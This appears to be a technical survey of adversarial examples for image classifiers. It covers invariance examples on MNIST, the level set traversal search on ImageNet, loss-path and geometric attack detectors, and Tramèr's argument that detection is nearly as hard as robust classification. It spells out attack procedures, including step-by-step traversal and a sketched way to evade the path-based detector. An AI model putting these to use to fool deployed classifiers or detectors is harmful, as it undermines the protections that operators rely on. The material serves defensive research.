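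The researchers measured the trade-off on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models could then resist large perturbations. For each digit, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within a perturbation limit, ε. With ε = 0.4, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same limit, and people gave 88% of these a new label.

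Tramèr and colleagues then tested the altered digits on a model whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change within 0.4 could move the prediction away from the correct label. The model gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, but it agreed with people on only 63. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but many of the altered digits it covers no longer match their original labels.

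Stronger adversarial training made the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained models with limits from 0 to 0.4, and the higher the limit, the less often the model agreed with people on the altered digits. Even limits below 0.1 left a model more vulnerable than one with no defence. With ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose label had changed, and a network trained against changes of that size agreed on none. This comparison used only 21 digits, but the pattern holds across their experiments. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same effect a year earlier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

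Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. With such uniform images, a crude feature like the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and small perturbations hardly change it. A model that relies on this feature can do well on the test set without using the digit's shape. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training brought the models' predictions closer to people's judgement, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

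### How level set traversal works

The program for MNIST needs a similar image from another class, which is easy to find for digits but hard for photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead start from any source image, such as a photo of a goose, and move it towards any target photograph, such as one of a Scottish terrier. Their search tries to stay close to a level set, which contains all inputs to which the model gives a class exactly the same probability.

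Let g be the gradient of the loss for "goose", a list that states for each pixel value how fast the loss rises when that value rises. A small step v changes the loss by

g·v + a remainder that shrinks with the square of the step's length

If a step v is at right angles to the loss gradient g, then g·v = 0, so the loss stays constant to first order. The confidence does too, because it depends only on the loss. Adversarial attacks instead move the image mostly along the gradient, where the loss changes fastest.

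The direct route to the target is rarely at right angles to g, so the method subtracts the part of it that runs along g:

v⊥ = v − (g·v / g·g) g

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the gradient g is (3, 4) and the desired move v is (10, 0). Then g·v = 30 and g·g = 25, so the method subtracts 30/25 × (3, 4) = (3.6, 4.8) from v. The remaining step, (6.4, −4.8), is at right angles to the gradient because 3 × 6.4 − 4 × 4.8 = 0.

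This step makes 6.4 units of progress towards the target instead of 10, and moves 4.8 units sideways. The loss of progress is large because in two dimensions only one line is at right angles to the gradient. In ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the subtraction removes one direction and leaves 150,527. If the gradient were unrelated to the direction of the target, the subtraction would on average remove only 1/150,528 of the move's squared length.

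The whole search repeats these steps:

1. Take the difference between the target and the current image, and subtract the part that runs along the gradient.
2. Move the image by 1% of the result.
3. Add a small correcting step that lowers the loss for the source class and changes no pixel value by more than 0.002.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source image, or after 400 rounds.

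The correction is necessary because level sets curve. In the disc example, suppose the confidence in "cat" depends only on the distance from the centre, and a cat starts 0.8 from the centre. Each step of length 0.1 at right angles to the gradient adds 0.01 to the squared distance. After 36 steps, the squared distance has grown from 0.64 to 1 and the cat is on the boundary, although no single step changed the confidence to first order. When Balasubramanian and colleagues left out the correction on ResNet-50, the final images remained visibly different from their targets. A correction of 0.0002 per pixel value was enough to fix this.

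With the correction, keeping the label "goose" hardly slowed the image's progress towards the dog. An unobstructed search that closes 1% of the remaining gap in each round would shrink the gap to 0.99^100, or 37%, of its size every 100 rounds. In a test with 500 images on the normally trained ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference from the target was 0.141 after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. Each value is 37% of the one before, as expected for an unobstructed search.

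### What the search found on ImageNet

For the main experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues paired each of about 1,000 source images with five random photographs from other classes. They measured the model's confidence in the source class along the straight lines from the source image to its five results, and over triangles whose corners were the source image and two of its results, using 66 evenly spaced blends per triangle. They tested normal and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer.

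| Model | Root-mean-square difference from target | Confidence at the source image | Average confidence on lines | Average confidence over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

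A difference of 0.008 is about two grey levels, so for the normal ResNet-50 the resulting images are nearly indistinguishable from the target photographs. They are therefore adversarial examples of those photographs, but the straight line from each one to its source image lacks the usual barrier.

Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average confidence over the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83, even though it lowered the confidence at the source image. The prediction thus withstood large changes to the image over a wider area. Part of the increase could arise because the search stopped farther from the targets in the adversarially trained model, which made the triangles smaller. But when the search on the normal model ended after 200 rounds, it was even farther from the targets (a difference of 0.052, compared with 0.029 for the adversarially trained model), and the average confidence was still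 only 0.70. Distance therefore probably explains no more than half of the increase.

These results are consistent with the purpose of adversarial training. The ResNet-50 had trained to resist changes of at most 4/255, or about 0.016, per pixel value. The largest pixel-value difference between a final image and its target photograph averaged 0.75, far outside that range.

The two transformers don't show the same clear trend. Adversarial training lowered the average confidence over triangles from 0.68 to 0.59, and lowered the confidence at the source image by the same amount. The part of the triangle within 0.1 of the source image's confidence shrank from 67% to 43%, while the part within 0.3 grew slightly, from 73% to 76%. The architecture may therefore affect whether adversarial training makes a model insensitive to larger changes, but two architectures are too few to tell.

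### A star inside the region

A set is star-shaped if it contains a centre that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues found straight high-confidence lines from each source image to altered versions of photographs from several other classes, like the arms of a star. They suggest that there may be as many arms as there are images in all the other classes. The confidence falls quickly just beyond the final image on each line, which puts that image near the tip of its arm.

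They call this substructure "star-like" and don't claim that the whole region is star-shaped. The experiment tested five arms per source image, and the search for each arm's endpoint started from that image. A straight line from the source image to another input in the same region may leave the region. For example, confidence collapses on most of the straight lines between ordinary targeted adversarial examples and real photographs, so many of those photographs can't be the centre of a star that covers the whole high-confidence set.

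The "dog" region around the "cat" disc has long arms everywhere but is not star-shaped. Straight lines from the dog at (2, 0) run through the region in most directions, but the disc blocks the line to the dog at (−2, 0). Any other choice of centre has the same problem, because the disc blocks the lines to the points directly behind it.

The triangles provide further evidence of gaps between the arms. In the normal ResNet-50, two sides of each triangle have an average confidence of about 0.96, while the whole triangle averages 0.56. Much of the area between two arms must therefore lie outside the high-confidence set. The arms may also have narrow gaps that the sampling missed, since each side of a triangle has only 11 of the 66 sampled points.

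Balasubramanian and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the straight arms. A ReLU network divides the input space into many patches, and its scores are affine within each one. Inside a patch, moving at right angles to a score's gradient leaves that score unchanged. A line that crosses n patches must be at right angles to up to n gradients, which typically leaves d − n of the d dimensions. Even with 1,000 patches, an ImageNet model would have more than 149,000 dimensions left. This shows that many straight lines can keep a score constant, but not why one should pass so close to any chosen photograph.

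### Attempts to fix it

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't encourage a network to use more features once a few are enough to predict the label. They propose training a second classifier to recover the label from the outputs that the main network doesn't use for its prediction, while training the main network to prevent this. Information about the class then has to move into the class scores. They prove that this works if the unused outputs end up with no information about the label and altering the image doesn't reintroduce any. The method also requires an invertible network, meaning one whose input can be reconstructed from its outputs, and most classifiers aren't invertible.

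Balasubramanian and colleagues expect a general remedy to be difficult. If the region for "goose" extended only towards dogs, developers could train the model on more pairs of geese and dogs. But the region extends towards images of every class, so there are too many combinations to cover. Training directly on the results of level set traversal would also be slow. On one graphics processor, 400 rounds for 100 images took 102 seconds, about four times as long as a 100-step PGD attack, and running only ten rounds leaves the image visibly different from its target.

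More recent studies confirm that predictions can stay the same under large changes, although they don't repeat the measurements on straight lines. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed the usual attack by requiring a large change and lowering the loss for the correct label. A ResNet-18 still classified every CIFAR-10 image correctly with a confidence of about 1, even when the change was as large as the image content. In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8% on the most heavily altered ones, though the 8% comes from only 12 judgements. People mostly answered that they couldn't tell what the image showed, so these are not invariance examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition. The attack also succeeded every time on an adversarially trained model. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) also produced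 random-looking images with near-perfect scores.

Adversarial training can bring the changes a model ignores closer to those people ignore. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), Tausani, Muratore and colleagues searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while ResNet-50's output for a class, such as "cup", stayed close to its original value. When they measured the difference in pixels, people recognised the class more often in images made for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in those made for a normal one. This advantage shrank when they measured the difference in the network's deeper layers. In the pixel-based test, the adversarially trained network's output fell by 34% on average, so the changes did affect it, although most of the output remained.

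## Can the loss along a path reveal an adversarial input?

The loss curve between an input and a real image of the predicted class helps show whether someone has altered the input. In a benchmark on small images, a detector that uses this curve correctly classified 93.7% of images as altered or unaltered when the attack was Carlini–Wagner, but only 69.8% when it was FGSM. It's unclear whether the loss barrier makes the detector work. If attacks are rare, nearly all the images it flags will be unaltered.

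### How the detector works

Vrabel and colleagues designed the detector after finding much higher barriers between real and adversarial images than between two real ones. They first choose a reference image for each class, which is an unaltered picture with a low loss for that class. To check a new input, the detector follows these steps:

1. Run the classifier on the input and note the predicted class.
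2. Blend the input with the reference image for that class in many different proportions.
3. Record the loss for the predicted class at each blend. These values form the loss curve.
4. Append the scores that the classifier gave the input, sorted from highest to lowest.
5. Find the most similar lists among stored ones from unaltered and adversarial images, and adopt the majority verdict.

Step 5 is k-nearest neighbours (KNN), a standard method in which the k nearest stored lists vote. Sorting the scores in step 4 discards which class received which score but keeps the size of the top class's lead. The detector uses only the straight line, so it doesn't need to build a bent path around a barrier.

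The detector reads only the classifier's scores, not its weights, gradients or the values in its internal layers, so it could work on a model that someone else hosts, as long as that model returns all its scores. It also needs a set of adversarial examples for the KNN to compare with.

It is also slow because the classifier must run on every point of the curve. With 250 points per line, as in the barrier measurements on GoogLeNet, checking one image would take about 250 times as much computation as classifying it. Vrabel and colleagues call their algorithm naive and leave an efficient version to future work.

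### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark comes from *SpectralDefense* by Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021). They attacked a VGG-16 network on the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using five untargeted attacks. They kept an image only if the network classified it correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards, and they paired each adversarial image with its original. This gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for CIFAR-100, and they set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing. FGSM, BIM and PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, or just under eight grey levels.

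Half the images are adversarial, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The benchmark also reports the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50% as well.

| Dataset | Attack | Path-based detector, accuracy / AUC (%) | Best baseline, accuracy / AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 69.8 / 76.8 | LayerMFS, 99.6 / 100 |
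| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 95.2 / 98.6 | LayerMFS, 99.2 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 91.8 / 97.4 | LayerMFS, 98.3 / 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 91.4 / 96.9 | LayerPFS, 86.1 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 93.7 / 98.3 | LayerPFS, 86.8 / 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 67.3 / 72.8 | LayerMFS, 99.5 / 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | BIM | 84.3 / 92.5 | LayerMFS, 97.1 / 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 88.9 / 95.2 | LayerMFS, 97.0 / 99.7 |
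| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 86.8 / 94.0 | Mahalanobis, 89.2 / 95.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | C&W | 92.9 / 97.3 | Mahalanobis, 89.0 / 94.7 |

All three baselines in the table read the network's internal layers, which the path-based detector doesn't need to do.

Vrabel and colleagues write that their method outperformed the baselines on DeepFool and C&W. Their results support this in three of the four cases, but for DeepFool on CIFAR-100 the Mahalanobis detector is ahead by 2.4 percentage points and has the higher AUC. With about 2,800 test images, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

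The comparison puts the path-based detector at a disadvantage in one respect, because Vrabel and colleagues tuned a single KNN for all five attacks, while Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each. A defender may not know which attack to expect, so a detector that works only on the attack it was tuned for is less useful than its score suggests.

Harder and colleagues also tested detectors on an attack they weren't trained on. After training on BIM, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 99.3% on BIM but only 20% on FGSM, which is far worse than guessing. Vrabel and colleagues report no such test, so it's unknown how well their detector would work on a sixth attack.

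KNN may be partly responsible for the poor result on FGSM. Harder and colleagues compared six classifiers on FGSM examples, using a simpler detector based on the frequencies in an image. Logistic regression reached 98.1%, but KNN reached only 72.5%. KNN may work better on loss curves, which are a different kind of measurement, but it would be easy to check by trying another classifier on the same curves.

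### Why do the scores differ between attacks?

Vrabel and colleagues attribute the differences to the attacks' objectives. They say that FGSM, BIM and PGD only raise the loss for the true class, while DeepFool and C&W also lower it for one specific wrong class. They expect this more controlled misclassification to produce a clearer barrier, which makes the attack easier to detect.

The results for BIM and PGD don't fit this explanation. Both attacks have the same aim as FGSM, so if it were right, the detector should do about as badly on them. But its best CIFAR-10 result was on BIM, at 95.2%, and its accuracy on PGD was slightly higher than on DeepFool for both datasets. FGSM was the only one of the five attacks on which the detector did badly.

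The way DeepFool and C&W work also suggests a different explanation, which is that both tend to produce images close to the decision boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. The version of C&W in the benchmark penalises the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and this penalty disappears once the lead is gone. After that, lowering the loss for the wrong class further doesn't improve the attack's objective, which then only favours a smaller perturbation.

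At the boundary, the predicted class has a probability of at most 50%, so its loss is at least 0.69. Correctly classified images usually have a much lower loss. The loss curve starts at the input, so its first value is the input's loss. The KNN could therefore recognise DeepFool and C&W examples by the model's low confidence in them, even if there were no barrier on the rest of the line.

Vrabel and colleagues report that leaving out the sorted scores did not reduce performance for DeepFool and C&W. The confidence explanation remains possible, because the curve already includes the model's confidence in its prediction.

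BIM and PGD may instead stand out because their many steps can push an image deep into a wrong region. In *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that attacks with very small perturbations left the model with low confidence, while PGD left it with high confidence. They used images from ImageNet and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. FGSM takes a single step of fixed size, so the model may often be about as confident in its examples as in ordinary images. If so, confidence alone could explain why the detector does well on four attacks and badly on FGSM.

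However, Chen and colleagues found that scores alone are a fairly weak signal. They trained a small network to detect attacks on an ImageNet classifier from its scores. The network was right 75.8% of the time on DDN, an attack that makes very small changes, and 60.6% on C&W. Their C&W attack aimed to go slightly past the boundary, which would make low confidence a less reliable sign of an attack than in the CIFAR benchmark.

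Vrabel and colleagues don't report how well the detector works with only the first value of each curve, or with only the values from the middle of the line. Those results would help to settle the question. If the detector did nearly as well with only the first value as with the full curve, the path would add little.

### How many alarms would be real?

Half the images in the benchmark are adversarial. In most real uses, attacks would be much rarer, and false alarms would outnumber correct ones even if the detector's accuracy stayed the same.

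Suppose the detector is right 93.7% of the time on both unaltered and adversarial images, and one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 inputs, there are 100 attacks and 99,900 unaltered images. The detector catches about 94 of the attacks and misses 6. It also raises a false alarm for 6.3% of the unaltered images, which is about 6,294. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

94 / (94 + 6,294) ≈ 1.5%

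| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the benchmark | 93.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The rate of one in 1,000 and the equal accuracy on both kinds of input are made up. Vrabel and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, so the detector could catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms than the example assumes. The example also assumes that every attack is C&W, that the attackers don't know about the detector, and that the unaltered images resemble those in the benchmark. If the attacks were all FGSM and the detector were right 69.8% of the time on both kinds of input, only about 0.2% of alarms would be real.

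A defender could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but the detector would then miss more attacks. If one in 1,000 inputs is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, even if the detector still caught 93.7% of attacks. The CIFAR-10 test set contains about 1,600 unaltered images, so a rate of 0.1% would mean one or two false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably. A detector that uses a simple KNN vote also can't be made stricter than requiring a unanimous vote.

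### What the benchmark leaves out

Harder and colleagues removed every image that VGG-16 misclassified before the attack, about 17% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so the benchmark contains no natural errors. A high barrier may only mean that a picture doesn't match the label, in which case the detector would flag many of these errors too. If it flagged all of them, as well as 6.3% of the correctly classified images, it would raise about 220 alarms for every 1,000 unaltered images. These alarms could still be useful, since most of the flagged predictions would be wrong, but a defender couldn't conclude from them that someone had tampered with the image.

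Vrabel and colleagues used one reference image per class and didn't report how the results change with a different choice. The earlier example of a "cat" disc of radius 1 surrounded by "dog" shows why the choice can matter. Suppose the reference dog is at (2, 0). The line from there to an ordinary dog at (−2, 0) crosses the disc, so a detector that looks for barriers would raise a false alarm. Now suppose an attacker moves a cat from (0.99, 0) to (1.01, 0), just across the boundary. The line from the reference dog to this point never enters the disc, so the detector would miss the attack unless the low confidence at the endpoint revealed it.

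If the reference dog were at (0, 2) instead, both verdicts would be right. The line to the ordinary dog stays at least 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, while the line to the altered cat passes within 0.90 of the centre. In a real network, comparing each input with several reference images might reduce such errors, but each extra image would require another full set of classifier runs.

Invariance examples could be a serious problem for this detector. The level set traversal of Balasubramanian and colleagues can produce an image with no barrier on the straight line to the photograph it started from. If an attacker started from the detector's reference image, the final image would have an almost flat loss curve, much like that of an unaltered image. The attacker would need to know the reference image and have access to the model's gradients. Balasubramanian and colleagues demonstrated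 the traversal on ImageNet models rather than on this VGG-16, and no published work has tested it against the detector.

Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how their method works might defeat it. They didn't test this because the current version isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to work out directly which changes would fool it.

The benchmark also differs from the experiment that inspired the detector. Vrabel and colleagues measured the high barriers on GoogLeNet with a targeted attack, but tested the detector on VGG-16 with untargeted attacks and much smaller images. They therefore have no detection score for the kind of attack and image used to measure the barriers. A minority of real pairs in the GoogLeNet experiment also had large barriers, so the detector could raise false alarms on high-resolution photographs.

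### Other detectors that blend images

The idea of detecting attacks by blending images predates the work on input space mode connectivity. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) used it in *Mixup Inference* on models trained with mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two images to predict the same blend of their labels. Such a model should respond roughly linearly to blends.

The detector blends the input with randomly chosen real images of the predicted class and measures how much the model's confidence in that class changes. Suppose each blend is half the input and half a real dog image. If the input is also a real dog image, the confidence of an ideal mixup-trained model in "dog" stays at 100%. If the input is a cat image altered so that the model labels it "dog", the blend is half cat image. If the perturbation loses all its effect in the blend, the confidence in "dog" falls to 50%.

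This method blends the input with many real images at one proportion, whereas the path-based detector blends it with one real image at many proportions. Averaging over many images makes the result depend less on any one image, but the method doesn't show where along a line the confidence falls.

Pang and colleagues tested their detector on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and PGD versions of the same images. Blending detected adversarial inputs better than the model's confidence in the unblended input, which did worse than guessing. This suggests that the model was often more confident in the PGD images than in the unaltered ones, which fits the confidence explanation for the path-based detector.

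Pang and colleagues also used the detector to decide when to apply a second kind of blending that tries to recover the correct label. On a mixup-trained model, the combination raised accuracy on images altered by a ten-step PGD attack from 3.6% to 33.7%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.8% to 82.9%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. The label-recovering method still improved accuracy when tested against attackers who knew about it, but the detector wasn't tested against informed attackers.

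*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) also compares each input with a stored example of the predicted class, but it uses gradient directions instead of blends.

As of October 2026, the path-based detector appears to have no published replication and no tests on vision-language models, which process images and text together. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses a vision-language model to detect attacks on other classifiers, but it measures how well the image matches a set of text prompts. This takes one run of the model per image and doesn't use a path.

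## How well do geometric detectors hold up?

Detectors that use geometric signals other than paths catch more than 90% of adversarial examples in some published tests. Most of these tests used attacks that ignore the detector, so they provide little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also casts doubt on the published results by showing that many of them, if they held against every attack, would imply that classifiers could be far more robust than any that existed at the time.

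### The bend of the boundary

Fawzi and colleagues' detector estimates the average curvature of the decision boundary near an image. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image just past the boundary, so the source and altered images lie on opposite sides of the same stretch of boundary. In the example of a "cat" disc surrounded by "dog", the circle bends around a point just inside it and away from a point just outside it. The average curvature therefore changes sign when an image crosses the boundary.

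It's less obvious why this should separate altered images from photographs, since every boundary has photographs on both sides. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, argues that photographs are so sparse in the input space that two of them never lie directly opposite each other across a boundary. Each has its own stretch of boundary nearby, and these stretches can all bend the same way relative to the photographs.

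In LeNet, the average curvature had one sign for 97% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and the opposite sign for 96% of altered ones. In NiN, the figures were 94% and 93%. The sign depends on which way the line perpendicular to the boundary points. The text and table of the 2017 preprint disagree about the sign near unaltered images, as do those of the thesis. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), gives the sign as negative in its text. The detector treats high curvature as evidence of an attack, which agrees with the text, so the table's signs are probably reversed.

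An ImageNet boundary has 150,527 principal curvatures at each point, too many to compute for every image. Fawzi and colleagues instead average the curvature over random directions v:

average curvature ≈ average of vᵀGv

The matrix G describes how the boundary bends, and vᵀGv is the curvature in direction v. If there are two principal curvatures, κ₁ and κ₂, the curvature in a direction at angle θ to the first principal direction is κ₁cos²θ + κ₂sin²θ. The average over all angles is (κ₁ + κ₂)/2, so the detector can estimate the mean curvature from random directions without finding the principal ones. The detector repeats the estimate for the boundary with each other class and averages the results.

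It also calculates G at the image itself rather than at the nearest boundary point. This avoids searching for that point but assumes that the image is close to the boundary.

On GoogLeNet, the detector distinguished ImageNet photographs from DeepFool examples with more than 95% accuracy at the best threshold, without training on altered images. It also recovered the original label for 92% of altered images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. Detection on GoogLeNet became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5. They attribute this to the method's reliance on local geometry and suggest combining it with other detectors, which tend to do worst on very small perturbations. They report no tests against attackers who know about the detector.

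### Distance and dimension inside the network

Two well-known detectors from 2018 look at the lists of numbers that a network computes in its internal layers, called features. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues measures how far an image's features h lie from the average features μ of a class:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated feature by 10, a deviation of 5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

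Ma and colleagues used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how many independent directions the data occupy around a point. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that radius. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d.

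One can estimate d from distances alone. If T₁ and T₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, a simple estimate is

d ≈ 1 / log(T₂/T₁)

With distances of 1 and 2, this gives an estimate of about 1.4, and with distances of 1 and 1.1, about 10.5. A single estimate is very noisy, so researchers average many of them or use more neighbours. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) reports that Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples had a higher local dimension than ordinary images in a network's hidden layers.

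The LayerMFS and LayerPFS baselines in the path-based detector's benchmark break the network's internal feature maps into spatial frequencies and classify inputs by the strengths or phases of those frequencies, so they are not geometric detectors.

### GradID

Razmjoo and colleagues measure the intrinsic dimension of gradients. For each image, they calculate how fast the loss changes with each weight in the network's last layer. They expect adversarial examples to lie in sharp, narrow parts of the loss landscape, which would confine these gradients to fewer directions. A set of gradients from adversarial images should then have a lower dimension than one from ordinary images. Ma and colleagues found the opposite for features.

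To check a single image, their detector works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradients for a reference set of unaltered images.
2. Add the new image's gradient to the set and estimate the dimension of the enlarged set.
3. Flag the image if the estimate falls outside the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles for unaltered images.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, GradID detected 92.7% of DeepFool examples, 96.4% of FGSM, 98.4% of BIM, and all PGD and C&W examples. On MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, the rates ranged from 85.4% to 95.3%.

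These figures are only the shares of adversarial images caught, so a detector that flagged every image would score 100%. Razmjoo and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate for CIFAR-10, but a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile necessarily leaves out a fifth of unaltered images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches every attack, a false-alarm rate of 20% means only about 0.5% of flagged images are adversarial.

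The design has a more basic problem, which is that it calculates the loss for the image's true label. In the last layer, the gradient for the weights of class c is

(p_c − y_c) h

where y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. If the network is confident and right, all these factors are close to zero. If it misclassifies the image, the true class has a probability below 50%, so its factor lies between −1 and −0.5. Misclassified images therefore tend to have much larger gradients, whether or not anyone has attacked them. A detector in real use wouldn't know the true label, and if it did, it could simply compare the label with the prediction. The high detection rates may owe a lot to this extra information.

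Razmjoo and colleagues list a "primary focus on non-adaptive attacks" among their method's limitations. They leave adaptive attacks, which are made by attackers who know about the defense, to future work.

### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

A claim that a detector is secure covers every change within the size limit, but a test with five attacks checks at most a handful of changes per image. The worst-case error is at least as high as the error on any of the five attacks, and it can be far higher.

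Even the rates for the listed attacks can overstate a detector's robustness. Suppose each of five attacks gets past a detector on 5% of images. If each attack succeeds on different images, an attacker who tries all five succeeds on 25% of images. A fair score would count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

Attacks designed only to fool the classifier do nothing to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for images that fool both. As Tramèr notes, many published detectors failed once attackers took them into account.

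### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about defences on CIFAR-10. The first is that Defence A classifies 90% of images correctly even when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The second is that Defence B, which can also reject inputs, succeeds on 90% of images when the limit is 8/255. Success means that it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version altered within that limit.

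Tramèr proves that the two claims are equivalent, apart from the amount of computation. Researchers would doubt the first claim at once, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that limit. The second sounds more modest because many researchers regard detection as the easier task.

The theorem requires a strict definition of robustness. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts and correctly classifies the unaltered image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every other input within ε of it. A detector that rejects everything is therefore not robust. To be robust, a classifier that cannot reject inputs must correctly classify every input within ε.

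Suppose a detector makes errors on a share α of unaltered images and fails to be robust at distance ε on a share β. From this detector, one can build a classifier that makes errors on at most α of unaltered images and fails to be robust at distance ε/2 on at most β. Given an input, this classifier follows two steps:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use the label of that one. If there is none, guess.

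To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on an image x, and let x̂ be a version of x altered by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. The search may find a different input x′, but by the triangle inequality x′ is still at most ε from x. The detector's guarantee covers that distance, so its label for x′ is correct.

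The distance halves because the guarantee has to cover both the attacker's step and the search's step. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with an ordinary dog at 0 and an ordinary cat at 10. The detector answers "dog" from −1 to 1 and "cat" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 8, since moving the dog by up to 8 in either direction never produces the answer "cat".

The classifier searches within a distance of 4. If an attacker moves the dog to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and finds only dogs. If the attacker moves it to 5.5, the search covers 1.5 to 9.5 and finds only cats, so the classifier is wrong. A search within a distance of 5.5 would find both animals, and the classifier couldn't tell which was the original.

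Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip. If the sender transmits 000, one flip produces a message such as 100, which is still closer to 000, while two flips produce one such as 110, which is closer to 111.

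A converse theorem shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 into a detector that is robust at distance ε. The detector rejects every input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently, including unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust.

### What "inefficient" means

The search in step 2 makes the new classifier impractical. The search has to find an accepted input whenever one exists, and no known method can guarantee that for a neural network in a reasonable time. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture could take only two values, there would be more than 10^924 combinations to check.

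Tramèr argues that a detector that implies a robust classifier is suspicious even if the classifier is too slow for anyone to run, because the classifier would still be a breakthrough. The construction uses the trained detector as it is and needs no extra training data. All the extra computation happens when the classifier labels an input, and nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust through slow computation at that stage. The evidence so far suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. For example, adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on 100% of CIFAR-10's training images, but much of this robustness doesn't carry over to new images.

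This part of the argument is a judgement rather than a theorem, and Tramèr says the question is open. If someone found a way to make classifiers more robust by using more computation, a strong detection claim would be less surprising.

### Checking published claims

The theorem makes it possible to compare a claim about detection with the much better tested results on classification. If a paper reports a detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then

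robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + error rate)

The true value may be higher, because one image can count towards two of the rates. Most papers measure the miss rate on a fixed list of attacks, so the result holds only if no other attack evades the detector more often.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than the best one known, in most cases by a wide margin. Some of the comparisons are:

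| Detector | Dataset | Limit ε | Robust accuracy implied by the detection results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | Length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel value | At least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | MNIST | Length 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
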